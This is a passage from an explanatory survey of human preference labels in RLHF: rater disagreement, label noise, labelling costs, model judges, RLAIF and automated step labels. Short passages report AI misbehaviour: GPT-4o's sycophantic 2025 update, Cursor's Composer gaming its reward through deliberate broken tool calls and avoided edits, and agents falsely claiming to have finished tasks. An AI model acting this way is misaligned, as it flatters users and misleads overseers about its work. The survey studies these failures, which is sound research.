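Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the held-out group. This small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned standards the contractors shared, though all the contractors were hired through the same two channels.

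It is harder to tell whether 72.4% is a good accuracy for InstructGPT's reward models. A reward model that always predicted the answer most raters would choose would still be marked wrong whenever an individual rater chose differently. If raters' errors are independent, that model would score between 73% and 84%, so InstructGPT's reward models could have been close to that score or more than ten points below it.

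### Several raters for each pair

Later datasets include several judgements of each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs on which raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They found this disagreement in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

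Four people have more chances to disagree than two, so these shares do not mean that the raters were worse than InstructGPT's. If each of the four independently chose the common answer 84% of the time, at least one would dissent on about half of all pairs.

Published agreement can also be much higher than the agreement among all the people who gave labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements for each of more than 40,000 pairs. They kept the three that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. This selection guarantees some agreement, because even if five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice.

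The next table shows how much the choice of ratings matters. It uses a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts large differences between two ratings much more heavily than small ones. The helpfulness figures come from *HelpSteer2* (2024), and Zhang and colleagues calculated those for the unfiltered preferences.

| Dataset and question | Ratings included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, which answer is better | All four | 0.27 |
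| HelpSteer2, which answer has the higher rating | All three to five | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2, how helpful an answer is | Initial ratings | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2, how helpful an answer is | The three closest, after quality control | 0.71 |
| HelpSteer3, which answer is better | The three closest, without heavily disputed pairs | 0.89 |

The questions differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the two helpfulness rows concern the same project, and much of the rise in agreement between them could come from dropping the ratings that disagreed.

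### Slips

Some labels are mistakes. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, one of the most widely used collections of human preferences, by having eight reward models score each pair of dialogues. No model agreed with the human label for 7% of the pairs, and only one to three did for another 19%.

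In one of the pairs with no support, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred an answer that suggested talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needed over one that recommended a bed or some toys.

Reward models can be wrong too, so three people rejudged a sample of 160 pairs. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases where no reward model supported the original label and most of the new raters also opposed it to plain mislabelling. This group makes up only 7% of the dataset, so mislabelling within it affects less than 5% of all labels.

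Mislabelling explained only 2% of the disagreements among the new raters. More often, the raters had different standards for a good answer (37%), used different criteria (29%) or faced a question that depended on personal taste (28%), such as where to go on holiday.

### Differences of taste and value

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 50 disputed pairs in each of their two datasets. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Differences in length and detail played a part more often, in 38% and 44%. For instance, raters split over whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better. In about a fifth of the disputes, the request was unclear and both answers were based on reasonable readings of it.

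These percentages are rough, because a dispute could have several causes and the three researchers who sorted the disputes agreed only moderately. Even so, the percentages make it implausible that carelessness causes most disagreement. For example, raters who disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be would not settle the matter by being more careful.

Raters also disagreed about refusals. Some wanted the model to help with a questionable request, others wanted it to decline, and others accepted a refusal but disliked its tone. Taking a majority vote on these cases trains the policy on the majority's view of safety.

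### Answers made up on the spot

In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters often have no existing opinion to report, although both explanations so far assume that they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no view, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers, called non-attitudes, change almost at random when someone asks again. In other cases, people weigh real considerations but form their preference while answering, so it depends on whatever the question brings to mind.

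Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and preferences formed on the spot in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where one person had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. The researchers classed 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences formed on the spot, but these percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

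Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, a rater scored a request for help defeating a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

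A developer who used these labels to decide what a model should refuse would therefore get noticeably different rules depending on which raters they kept. The filtered labels are not necessarily the right ones. Someone who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so a measure of consistency can favour strict raters even if they did not think more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. Their evidence is strongest for scores on a scale, and people may find it easier to choose consistently between two concrete answers.

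The way a company trains its raters can also affect their ratings. In HelpSteer3, raters hired through one company mostly called one answer "better", while those hired through another more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company had encouraged firmer judgements, although the second company's raters also had different and possibly easier tasks.

### What wrong labels do to training

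Researchers can measure the damage from wrong labels only if they know the right ones. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to label which answers were better, then deliberately reversed some of the labels. They trained small policies on this data with DPO and used the same reward model to measure how often a policy's text scored higher than the starting model's.

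When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Policies trained with 45% wrong labels still beat the starting model more than half the time, but policies trained on random labels did worse than that model.

The formula for random error in a verifier explains this shape. If a share $n$ of labels is reversed, the remaining signal is $1 - 2n$. Raising the error rate from 0 to 10% reduces the signal from 1 to 0.8, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to 0. Below 50%, more data can compensate. At 40%, a developer would need roughly 25 times as many comparisons as with error-free labels, because the signal is a fifth of its full strength and random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

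Real labels may contain errors at rates in the range where the damage grows. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences contradicted a reference judgement, such as an expert's, though some of these contradictions must reflect differences of opinion. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reversed up to 20% of the preferences in simulated robot tasks and found that their method's performance also declined only gradually.

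Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three kinds of error: preferences reversed at a fixed rate, preferences reversed mostly when two responses were closely matched, and random noise added to the rewards. At equal error rates, all three did about the same harm, and a stronger KL penalty generally did not reduce it. None of the three systematically favoured a feature that a policy could learn to produce.

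Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated labelling errors that depend on the answers, using features such as length to choose which labels to reverse. With 40% reversed, the share of correctly labelled test pairs that a small DPO-trained model ranked correctly fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to chance. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a smaller fall, from 63.6% to 55.2%, when the same share of labels was reversed at random. The experiments used different setups, so this is only suggestive evidence that errors that depend on the answers do more harm than random ones.

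Xu and colleagues tried to undo the damage by estimating, for each pair, the probability $\varepsilon$ that its label was reversed. If $P$ is the chance that a rater truly prefers an answer, the chance of seeing that preference in the data is

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)$$

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless key presses with the same formula, setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ for every pair. Xu and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ vary and trained a small model to predict it from features of the two answers. With 40% of labels reversed, accuracy stayed at 70.8%. The test favoured the method because the researchers reversed labels using the same type of simple formula that they used to detect the reversals. Real raters may err in patterns that such a formula cannot describe.

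Accuracy on test pairs is also a poor predictor of how the policy's own writing changes. In the same experiment, ordinary DPO lost 16 points of accuracy, but its win rate against the starting model, as scored by a model judge, fell only from 67% to 64%. On another dataset, its win rate fell from 87% to 27%.

### Errors that raters share

Adding more raters can strengthen a bias they share. If two answers are equally good and each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the longer one, two raters will disagree 48% of the time, which looks like ordinary noise. But a majority vote of five raters will favour the longer answer 68% of the time.

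Length is the best-documented bias of this kind. It explained about a third of the larger summariser's advantage in Stiennon and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found a general preference for longer answers, though individuals in their own data often disagreed about length. A confident tone can also mislead raters. Tone is quicker to judge than accuracy, so a hurried rater may take confidence as a sign that a claim is correct.

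Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal such influences. The HelpSteer2 project told its raters to focus on substance and had them justify each choice in writing. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of the justifications mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned anything related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The instructions may have worked, but a rater swayed by a confident tone would probably not know it, and one who did notice would have little reason to write it down after being told to focus on substance.

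A bias towards agreement became a public problem in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

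The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased the user, and agreement often pleases people.

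Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release included none specifically for sycophancy, and it released the model.

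Researchers have found that RLHF can make human evaluators more likely to approve a model's wrong answers, even when the model doesn't flatter them.

### Better labels and weighted raters

The simplest remedy is to collect better judgements. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. Raters followed detailed guidelines and could search the internet but not use language models. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of whether they rank the better answer higher, about ten points above the previous best. But the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and much more varied, so the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from clearer criteria or better-qualified raters.

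Developers can also clean labels they already have. Yeh and colleagues built an automatic method to do this, aimed at the causes of unreliability they had found. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a model trained on the cleaned Anthropic data beat or tied one trained on the original data up to 77% of the time.

Another approach is to give more reliable raters more influence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues adapt a statistical method from the 1970s that does this without being given any correct answers. The program starts with a guess at the right answer for each pair. It then estimates how often each rater gives that answer and recalculates the answers, counting the more reliable raters more heavily. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

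Huang and colleagues then trained policies with more weight on pairs where reliable raters agreed. If five equally reliable raters vote 3 to 2, the pair gets a weight of about 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote. The program also classed many more pairs as ties and left them out, with the share of ties in MultiPref rising from 12% to 29%.

With DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests scored by a model judge, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Discarding the pairs about which raters felt least confident raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. With Qwen2.5, a stronger starting model, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Other combinations ranged from a slight fall to a gain of 20 points on the same test. The largest gain came in a case where the standard method had failed badly.

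The results on HelpSteer2 are hard to interpret because the dataset does not identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first judgement of a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Any gain may have come more from down-weighting disputed pairs than from identifying reliable raters.

This method measures reliability by agreement with other people, so a careless rater and one who sincerely holds a minority view can receive the same low score. If most raters share a bias towards long answers, a rater who resists it will look unreliable.

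### Keeping disagreement instead of removing it

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. 1957 refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, while 1963 refers to the creation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Each date makes sense to people with different histories, but a reward model trained to pick one preferred answer will push the policy towards whichever date more raters chose.

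Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a question were acceptable, without making them choose a favourite. Three people judged each of 107 questions. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority, so choosing only the best answer would have discarded at least one other that most raters accepted.

This shows that making raters choose one answer leaves out many others they would accept, but it is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written explanations, in which participants gave local and practical reasons for accepting an answer, are better evidence for the cultural argument.

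A standard reward model cannot record such disagreement. In the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, whether raters don't care which they get or are evenly split between strong preferences for each. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted a clear winner on disputed pairs about as firmly as on pairs where raters agreed.

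Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of rewards, described by a mean and a standard deviation. A difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose two answers have the same mean and their rewards vary independently. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will see a tie. If both are 1, it predicts that only 28% will see a tie and 29% will strongly prefer one of the answers.

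On MultiPref, this reward model and an ordinary one both predicted raters' choices with 66% accuracy, but this one was better at recognising disputes. Given one disputed pair and one on which raters agreed, it would pick out the disputed pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model. This is an improvement, but still far from dependable, since guessing gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues used their models to find disputed questions in tests of language models and did not train a policy with them.

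Collecting more judgements per prompt may help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. With ten judgements, a developer can see whether opinion is divided, which is rarely possible with two or three.

A count of votes still cannot separate sincere disagreement from answers made up on the spot, known as non-attitudes. Asking the same people again after a few days, or with different wording, helps because answers based on settled values should stay the same, while non-attitudes usually change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least a small part of each dataset for this reason. But if one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will answer consistently, so repetition will not reveal the problem, and the remedy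 is to write a clearer question.

Once developers know that a disagreement is real, they still have to decide how the policy should handle it. It could ask the user what they want or give several answers, and the choice of judge affects which one training favours. Zhang and colleagues had a model judge score replies to unclear requests out of 10. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, so training against such a judge would teach a policy to stop asking.

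## 2022 to 2026: what human labels cost and how long they take

If a developer updates a policy, say, 1,000 times, with 64 prompts per update and 16 rollouts per prompt, the run needs 1,024,000 scores. If a rater takes 4 seconds per score, about the time contractors needed to compare two short Atari clips in 2017, scoring takes about 1,140 hours. Five minutes is more realistic for a long answer that needs some checking, and at that rate the total is about 85,000 hours, or more than 40 working years.

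Hiring more people shortens the wait but does not remove it. At 5 minutes per score, 40 raters would take a little over two hours to score the 1,024 rollouts in one update, and training would have to stop until they finished. If they worked eight hours a day, the run would last about 267 working days. A second run with different settings would need another million scores, because the policy would produce different rollouts.

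With a reward model, the number of human judgements no longer depends on the number of rollouts. If raters spend 5 minutes on each of 20,000 comparisons, the labelling takes about 1,700 hours, or 2% of the 85,000 hours. The developer can also reuse the reward model in later runs, as long as the policy keeps producing the kind of text the raters compared.

### What one human judgement costs

Laboratories rarely publish what they pay for a label. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and puts a smaller contract with a data company at about $500,000. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a comparison of two summaries of a Reddit post cost about $0.67, based on the list price of Google's annotation service. The estimate assumes that the rater reads only about 300 words, so comparisons that require research or calculation would cost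 more.

Judging long tasks takes far more time. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. Some runs lasted 100 steps. The annotators, all computer-science graduate students, read every screenshot, action and written thought before giving a verdict and their reasons. Three annotators independently judged each of 1,128 runs. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers together examined each of the others.

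With a further check of the hardest cases, this took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per run. That total includes the reviewers' time, so an annotator averaged at most about 14 minutes per run. Annotators also graded the successful runs and classified the failures, so giving only a verdict would have been quicker. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, labelling cost about $35 per run. The further check covered 373 difficult runs and found 18 with the wrong verdict.

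Step labels can be priced per step or per solution. PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of maths solutions with step labels, has about 11 labels per solution, so if a solution cost a dollar to label, each label would cost about 9 cents. The price per solution is fairer to compare with the price of outcome supervision, because a rater without an answer key does about the same work to judge the outcome as to label the steps.

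Developers also pay for labels they can't use. PRM800K lost about a quarter of its raw labels to quality checks and unfinished work, and Sun and colleagues dropped 109 of their 1,128 runs after people had annotated them. If comparisons cost $0.67 each and a quarter are unusable, each usable one costs $0.89.

### Model judges

Sun and colleagues also worked out what the same kind of verdict would cost from model judges. For a modest training run that needs 51,200 verdicts, the total would be about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, two of the strongest models available when they ran their tests. The same verdicts would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small open model that they trained for this purpose.

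OS-Shepherd-9B, the cheaper judge, makes more mistakes than Claude Opus 4.8, mainly on difficult runs. Across the whole benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human verdict 89.7% of the time and OS-Shepherd-9B 86.1%. On the 284 hardest runs, the figures were 69.7% and 60.2%. About 70% of those hard runs had failed, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have done as well as the best model. For all the judges, the most common error was to accept an unfinished task as complete, often because the agent claimed to have finished it. In training, that error would reward a policy for falsely claiming to have finished.

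Speed is less of a problem. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a model judge read whole attempts at simulated household tasks and marked the steps that made progress, caused an error or repaired one. A single H100, a common data-centre GPU, handled 61 to 109 calls to the judge per minute with prompts of about 7,000 tokens, and about 627 with short prompts. With the long prompts, 1,024,000 calls would take one GPU 6.5 to 12 days, or 16 GPUs less than a day.

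Chen and colleagues paid an online service about $0.20 to judge 128 attempts. In most of their runs, the policy spent about three-quarters of the training time generating text, so judging added little delay. But when the service was congested, one training step took 1,259 seconds, compared with 340 to 420 seconds in later runs. People reviewed 54 of the judgements, chosen to include difficult cases, and found 63% correct and 15% seriously wrong.

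| Judge | Task | One judgement | 1,024,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Compare two Atari clips | 3 to 5 seconds | 850 to 1,400 hours |
| Annotation service | Compare two short summaries | $0.67 | $690,000 |
| Three annotators, with reviews | Judge a computer-use run | 43 minutes | 730,000 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge a computer-use run | $0.08 | $80,000 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Judge a computer-use run | $0.0013 | $1,400 |
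| Model judge in Chen and colleagues | Mark the steps of a household task | $0.0016 | $1,600 |

Only the three rows on computer-use runs cover the same task, and the human figure in those rows includes extra checks that a developer might skip in training.

### Tests and answer keys

An automatic verifier costs very little per score. A computer can compare a final answer with a stored one in a tiny fraction of a second. Unit tests take longer because the computer has to run the code, and checking a computer-use task requires access to the machine in its final state. But the main expense comes before training, when someone has to write the tests or collect the right answers. Sun and colleagues point out that each hand-written verifier works for only one task, and that many real tasks have no outcome a program can check.

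How much this adds to each score depends on how often the developer reuses a task. If a programmer needs 30 minutes to write the tests for one task, a set of 1,000 tasks takes 500 hours. In the example run, each task would come up 64 times and produce 1,024 rollouts, so the tests would take about 1.8 seconds of human work per score. If each task came up just once, the run would need 64,000 tasks and 32,000 hours of programming, or almost two minutes per score. Reusing tasks saves programming time but gives the policy more chances to memorise their solutions.

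Writing the tasks also takes work. For their benchmark, Sun and colleagues had people write about 1,500 instructions, and only about 800 passed a check by other annotators. They needed many more for training, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, write some of the tasks and their verifiers. A second model reviewed these, and programs then removed near-duplicates and confirmed that the code ran. This greatly reduces the human work, but a verifier that runs without errors can still check the wrong thing. Sun and colleagues used the model-written tasks only for training.

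### Why labels arrive late

According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference labels lasts about six weeks, and the data company delivers a batch each week. The buyer uses the first weeks to correct the instructions and often has to discard much of the data from them. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers have to book raters for maths and programming weeks ahead. Postponing the work is difficult because the companies plan their raters' time weeks or months in advance.

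Weekly updates date back to the early chatbots. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies with new comparisons about once a week. Meta collected preferences for its 2023 model, Llama 2, in 14 stages.

Chen and colleagues report 340 to 420 seconds per update for a small model, so 1,000 updates take four to five days. If labels arrive in weekly batches, a run of that length can end before the first labels on its outputs arrive.

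Old comparisons stay accurate but become less useful as the policy changes. Suppose the first policy often gets dates wrong in its summaries, and raters mostly choose the summary with the right dates. The reward model learns to penalise wrong dates. Once the policy always gets dates right, its summaries differ in other ways, such as which facts they include, and the old labels contain little information about those differences. Further training then pushes the policy towards whatever small preferences the reward model happens to have. This is why Lambert advises collecting comparisons on answers from the model in training or a close relative.

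Poor timing can also waste money. If a team's training software isn't ready when the labels arrive, the model being trained may have changed by the time the team can use them. A team may also have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts because its contract is still running. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a final model.

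### Learning from everyday use

A product with many users can collect feedback much faster. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses its users' reactions to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or a million about every four minutes, although not every request leads to a suggestion.

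The basic reward is simple. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore gains from showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The product's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

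Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming requests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science) that a new version can reach users as often as every five hours. Cursor runs each version through its standard tests before release. In a test against the previous version, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

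Fast feedback did not prevent reward hacking. Composer uses tools, for example to read files, and the training system at first discarded any example in which it had called a tool incorrectly. A broken call therefore never earned a negative reward, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

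Users do this labelling without pay, but they also have to put up with any version that turns out worse. Their reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Reactions also measure approval rather than quality, and the two differed in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. This risk is smaller for code because a bad edit often causes visible problems later. The wait for feedback will probably grow as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour, but someone who leaves an agent to work alone may not return for several hours.

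Smaller developers could try something similar. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal assistant on the replies it receives. A judge model uses each reply to rate the previous answer as good, bad or neither. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a hint, and training moves the assistant towards what it would have written with that hint. The judging and training run separately from the assistant, so users do not have to wait for them.

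In tests where other AI models played the users, the assistant adapted to a user's preferences after about 10 sessions. These simulated users may state their wishes more clearly and consistently than people do. The experiment shows that the method can extract a signal from conversation, but not how well it works when real users give vague or mistaken replies.

### Letting a model make the comparisons

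Another way to save human labour is to have a language model choose between two answers and train the reward model on its choices. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to harmful requests. People wrote a short list of principles. The model first criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and learned to imitate the revised versions. It then wrote pairs of answers, and a model picked the one in each pair that better followed a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness.

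Raters found the new model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, the principles and the final evaluation.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one summarising policy on a model's preferences and another on people's. Raters preferred the policy trained on AI preferences to a model trained only by imitation 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human preferences 73% of the time. When raters compared the two policies' summaries directly, they chose each about equally often. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, less than a tenth of the price of a human label. People still had to write the labelling instructions and judge the results.

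Later results suggest that this depends on the task. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained policies with DPO on either GPT-4o's labels or human labels, then used a model to compare each policy's answers with those of its starting model. On Reddit summaries, the policies won 59.2% of the time with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, they won 49.2% of the time with GPT-4o's labels and 55.7% with human labels. GPT-4o's labels worked almost as well as human ones for summaries but brought no improvement over the starting model on the dialogues, possibly because people agree more about what makes a good summary than about how to handle a questionable request.

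Combining several model judges can make the labels more reliable. To train OS-Shepherd, Sun and colleagues had a varied group of strong models judge each computer-use run and kept only the runs on which almost all of them agreed, about 85%. A majority vote would have helped much less, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Judges that agree can still share a mistake, and the runs they disagree about are often the ones from which a reward model could learn most. The method also relied on the benchmark's human verdicts to show which judges were accurate and how they erred.

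### Sending the difficult cases to people

Xu and colleagues have people label the difficult cases that a model is likely to get wrong. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), starts with GPT-4o labelling every pair of answers. A reward model trains on these labels, and the system then checks how well it agrees with each one:

$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

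Here "chosen" and "rejected" refer to GPT-4o's label for the pair. A large positive $\Delta$ means the label fits the pattern in the other labels, so it is probably right. A low or negative $\Delta$ means the label conflicts with that pattern or the reward model scores the two responses about the same.

The system sets its thresholds from the shape of the sorted $\Delta$ values. If it treats labels with $\Delta$ above 2 as reliable, it automatically reverses those below −2, because the pattern strongly favours the opposite label. People start labelling the pairs just above −2. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times for extra weight, and GPT-4o's more reliable labels, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. The cycle repeats, and each new reward model reveals different errors.

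On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference preferences 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised the figure from 78.8% to 88.0%. On the dialogues, each label on a carefully chosen pair improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. In a separate test on the dialogues, five rounds without any human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, so the method can't improve much without them.

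Policies trained on the resulting data did slightly better than those trained entirely on human labels, according to a model judge. They beat the starting model 58.1% of the time on the dialogues, compared with 55.7% for policies trained on human labels, and 62.3% of the time on the summaries, compared with 60.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method filtered out noise in the human labels.

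The saving may be smaller in practice. No reward model could reach about 90% accuracy against labels from raters who disagree as often as InstructGPT's did, so the reference preferences were probably more consistent than ordinary human choices. Noisier raters would make each correction less reliable, and repeating a correction several times in the training data would also repeat its errors.

The 6% is also a share of labels, not hours. Difficult pairs may take longer to judge, and if they took three times as long as an average pair, 6% of the labels would take 18% of the time needed to label every pair. People must also write the task description and the principles for GPT-4o, and check a small sample of its labels at the start. In each round, the next reward model can't be trained until people have finished labelling. To limit these delays, Xu and colleagues recommend dividing the human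 labelling into about two batches, because smaller batches brought no clear benefit in their tests.

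## 2023 to 2026: step labels made without people

Targeted labelling still requires people to judge the hardest few per cent of the data. Since 2023, researchers have tried to label mathematical reasoning without any human raters. An answer key does not show which step of a solution is wrong, but a model can try to finish the solution from any point, and a program can count how many attempts reach the right answer.

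### Scoring a step by what follows it

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled a step in a written solution by cutting the solution off there and having a second model, the completer, finish it several times. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both are known as Monte Carlo labels because they rely on random sampling.

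Suppose the completer writes eight continuations after each step of a solution. Six succeed after step 3, but only one succeeds after step 4.

| Cut after | Right answers | Soft label | Standard error | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Step 4 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 1 |

The standard error of a soft label is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the share of successes and $N$ the number of continuations. The label falls by 0.625 at step 4, and the standard error of that fall is about 0.19, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain. A fall from six successes to five would be almost no evidence of a real change. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

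The hard label misses the problem at step 4 because one continuation still succeeded. It is also unstable. If each continuation has a true one in eight chance of success, all eight will fail about 34% of the time, and the step will get a 0 instead.

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using eight continuations per step. If the average solution has six steps, that comes to about 21 million continuations. They trained their PRMs on hard labels, which were easier to use and worked about as well as soft ones.

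A PRM trained this way chose among 256 solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On 500 MATH problems, its choice was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. On MATH it also beat a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. This does not show that the sampled labels were more accurate than the human ones, because there were about four times as many of them and they described solutions by models similar to the one under test, while PRM800K describes solutions by a GPT-4-based model.

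Wang, Li and colleagues used their PRM in reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had not done, and gave a reward after every step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM gave a single reward at the end. But the PRM was then worse than a majority vote at choosing among the improved policy's solutions, at 41.1% against 42.3%. The researchers think the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy.

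### A chance of success is not correctness

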